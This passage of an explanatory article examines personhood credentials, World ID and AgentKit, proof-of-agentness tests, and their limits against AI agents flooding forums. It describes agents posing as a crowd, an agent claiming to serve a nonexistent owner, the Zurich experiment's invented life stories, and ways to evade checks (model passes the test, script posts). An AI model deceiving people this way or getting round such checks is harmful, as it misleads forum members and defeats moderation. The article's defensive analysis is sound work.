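4. The phone combines the private key with the forum's name to compute a code. The code is the same every time the person uses that forum, so it serves as a pseudonym, but the forum can't work out the key from it.
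5. On another site, the same calculation produces a different code. The two sites can't match the codes, even if the issuer helps them.
6. The credential expires after a set period, or the issuer checks again that the right person holds it.

The forum can now count each person's accounts without knowing anyone's name. It could allow one account per code, or three. If a banned person tries to rejoin with the same credential, the forum will see the same code and can refuse. At present, a banned operator can often return the next day with a new account.

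Adler and colleagues think AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the design relies on both limits. The first requires a physical step at some point in enrolment, such as the visit someone once made to get a passport. The second holds only until somebody, with or without AI, breaks the scheme in use, so issuers would need a way to replace it.

### Proving something without revealing it

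Step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He shows Ana the balls, hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them.

If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. Similarly, a phone without a valid key would almost certainly fail the forum's test, and a phone that passes doesn't reveal which key it has.

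This protects only the credential, so sites can still track people in other ways, for instance through their browsers. A dishonest site could also ask members to upload a passport and pretend that the credential requires it.

### A person, or a different person?

Proof that an account has a person behind it is much weaker than proof that the person is unique. The passkeys in Reddit's selective checks provide only the first. To establish uniqueness, an issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone who has already enrolled. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

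| Method | How the issuer finds duplicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | It records which documents people have already used | Some people have no documents |
| Biometrics | It compares a scan of the iris, palm or fingerprint with earlier scans | It has to process sensitive data on a scanner that people can trust |
| Vouching | It examines which existing members vouch for the applicant | Someone with two separate social circles may get two credentials |

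As a system grows, biometric checks wrongly flag a larger share of newcomers as already enrolled, because each newcomer is compared with more people. If a scanner mistakes one person for another once in a billion comparisons, about 1.8% of honest newcomers would match a stranger in a system with 18 million members, and nearly all would in a system with 5 billion.

Each issuer can guarantee uniqueness only among its own credentials. If a forum accepts three issuers, one person could hold three accounts and make 144 posts a day instead of 48. Adler and colleagues accept this because having several issuers gives people a choice. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since 144 is less than 1% of 24,000.

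### World ID and government wallets

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. It uses a device called an Orb to scan a person's irises. The company, formerly Worldcoin, offered people cryptocurrency to be scanned (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*).

World ID had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026, about 17.9 million people had signed up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That equals only 15% of Reddit's daily users, so if Reddit required an Orb scan for every account, it would shut out at least 85% of those users until they could get one.

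A person can have a World ID without having had an Orb scan. The app handles three types of proof, and only "Proof of Human" requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Axios reports that each company using World ID chooses its level of verification. Members of a forum that advertises "verified humans" would need to know which level the forum chose.

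World is also ending its token rewards and turning to paid verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's newer products include tools for banks. Banks can easily pay for such checks, but many volunteer-run Mastodon servers already lose money and might not be able to.

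Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman's Iris-Scanning Company Now Wants to Verify Who's Behind Your AI* (2026) counts at least six countries that have banned World's biometric collection, fined the company or ordered it to delete data. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some bans didn't last, so the count overstates how many restrictions remain in force.

Other identity companies face similar problems. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Yoti planned to withdraw the app from Spain on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates. The app could return to the app store if Yoti wins its appeal.

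Governments could issue credentials based on documents that most people already have. Adler and colleagues suggest building on digital driving licences and passports, and they mention the EU's digital identity wallet and a "Person Credential" from the Canadian province of British Columbia as related projects. But a digital ID can serve as a personhood credential only if it hides who the holder is and gives each site its own code. Estonia's national card, which lets people sign contracts online, does not hide which citizen is signing.

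### One allowance for all of a person's agents

A person with a credential could also vouch for AI agents. An agent would then show the forum its owner's code, and all agents with the same code would share one allowance. If an owner ignored complaints about an agent, the forum could stop accepting that owner's agents.

Adler and colleagues describe a deception in which an agent admits to being an AI but claims to work for a person who doesn't exist. An identity notice wouldn't prevent this. They also expect honest owners to vouch for their agents voluntarily, which would make people suspicious of agents nobody vouches for.

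World launched a version of this, called AgentKit, in March 2026. The search company Exa uses it to give free searches to agents, as Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains:

1. An agent asks for a search, and Exa replies with a request for payment and a challenge.
2. The agent signs the challenge with its digital wallet.
3. Exa looks up the wallet in a public register and finds an anonymous number for the person behind it.
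4. If that person has made fewer than 100 free searches that month, the search is free. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Someone with 50 agents still gets 100 free searches a month, whereas a limit per agent would have allowed 5,000. World tested the same principle by selling 500 hats to agents, at most one per verified person. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans Behind AI* reports that creating extra agents did not help anyone buy more.

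These examples show that software can count people instead of agents, but not that it can stop a determined manipulator, who has a stronger incentive to cheat than someone who wants a hat. Exa also limits only free use. An engineer at the World Foundation argues in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that agents able to pay can monopolise scarce things such as tickets. A forum would therefore have to refuse to sell posts beyond its limit, because a manipulator could afford to buy them.

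AgentKit also seems less private than the design by Adler and colleagues. If an agent shows the same wallet to two sites, the sites can tell that it is the same agent, and the register may also let them link it to its owner's other agents.

If one person owned all 40 agents on the gardening forum, a shared token bucket would let the agents take five actions in a burst instead of 200, and they would have one vote instead of 40. But if 40 people owned one agent each, the agents would keep all 200 actions and 40 votes. A limit per person can stop one operator from posing as a crowd, but it does little about a cascade among agents with different owners.

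Companies don't fit this scheme well because the credentials belong to people. The battery company could ask 30 employees to vouch for one agent each, and the forum would see 30 owners with no sign that they shared an employer. Even an honest company's support agent would depend on the credential of an employee who might leave.

The credential also doesn't identify the owner. A forum can suspend an anonymous code, but someone who loses money because of an agent's false advice can't tell from the code whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some uses will need a way to identify the particular person behind an agent.

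### Checking for an agent instead of a person

Some sites welcome agents but need to keep out simpler programs. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a check that looks for evidence that a language model took part in an exchange, for instance by interpreting a page or choosing an action. Xu and Li reason that a script can submit junk with almost no computation, while an agent has to use computing power on each step.

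In the main test, software fills a story template with random facts and asks a question about the story. The stories run from 591 to 1,090 words. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, typically within a few seconds. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

A script with a 21% success rate would have a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts at fresh questions. A site would have to limit retries or, as Xu and Li suggest, remove the easy questions. They also warn that the templates must stay secret, because a programmer who knew them could write a script to solve them.

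A second method is to examine how visitors behave on a page. In a trial on a shopping site, four classifiers distinguished between visits by people, scripts and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8%. They recognised every visit by a person, but the final test included only four people.

| | Personhood credential | Proof of agentness |
|---|---|---|
| What the site learns | A distinct person is behind the account | A language model took part |
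| What it is meant to stop | One person posing as many | Scripts posing as agents |
| What happens to 500 agents with one owner | They share one allowance | They can all pass |

Proof of agentness therefore does nothing to prevent Sybil attacks by agents. The test used an average of 1,647 tokens, the small units of text that models process. At $1 per million tokens, 500 agents could each pass it once for a total of 82 cents. An operator could also use a model to pass the test and then post with a script, as Xu and Li point out. More frequent tests would make that harder but would also cost honest agents more.

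A site for agents could sensibly use both checks. Proof of agentness would keep out the lowest-effort spam, and a credential would limit what each owner could do with the agents that got in.

### Buying and borrowing credentials

An operator who wants 500 accounts could pay 500 people for the use of their credentials. The system's privacy would help hide this, because the forum would receive 500 unrelated codes.

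Adler and colleagues reply that a credential would be much harder to buy than an account, because supply is limited and people have a reason to keep the only one they can get from an issuer. If holders charged $20 a month each, 500 credentials would cost $10,000 a month, compared with $45 for the Reddit accounts. Bans would also be expensive, because the operator would have to find another credential holder for each one banned. Expiry dates and repeat checks would make long-term rentals harder.

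I think this reply is right about a mature system but too optimistic about a new one. People will guard a credential that they need every day. But someone who had their irises scanned for a cryptocurrency reward, and who uses no site that requires the resulting credential, might sell access to it for very little.

### The power of issuers

An issuer decides who counts as a person online. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a company could favour the sites that pay it. A dishonest issuer could also add 500 invented people to its list, and a forum could not tell them from real ones.

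Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers, outside audits and software that anyone can inspect. Having several issuers would help someone whom one issuer had turned away, if forums accepted credentials from the others. It would do less to stop credentials for invented people, since a single corrupt issuer could supply them. Audits are therefore essential, and a forum should be ready to drop an issuer that fails one.

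Issuers should also keep as little data as possible, but this makes lost credentials harder to replace. If an issuer has no record of which key belongs to whom, it can't easily cancel the key on a stolen phone. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods, so that a thief can't use the key for long and the owner can soon get a new one.

### People without documents

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. A site that accepted only credentials based on government ID would exclude people without one. Biometrics or vouching could include many of them, although the people most afraid of a government may be the least willing to have their eyes scanned.

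Another reply is to make the credential optional. The gardening forum could let anyone post but count votes only from verified members. This would protect the front page from fake votes without stopping anyone from posting. However, members without a credential would have no say in what appeared there. Adler and colleagues also warn that readers may start to dismiss anything from an unverified account, even if it is true.

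### What a verified person can still do

A credential shows who may open an account but not who writes the posts. A verified member could paste in a chatbot's answers or later hand the account to an agent. A forum that forbids this would still need other signs to detect violations, such as an account that is active at all hours.

Adler and colleagues reply that the credential is meant to limit the scale of deception, and that a lie spreads less easily without a crowd of fake supporters. The Zurich experiment on Reddit suggests another benefit. The accounts that escaped Reddit's filters posted so few comments that one person could have posted them all under a limit of 48 a day. But the comments would all have come from one account, and anyone who looked at its profile could have seen that the invented life stories were inconsistent.
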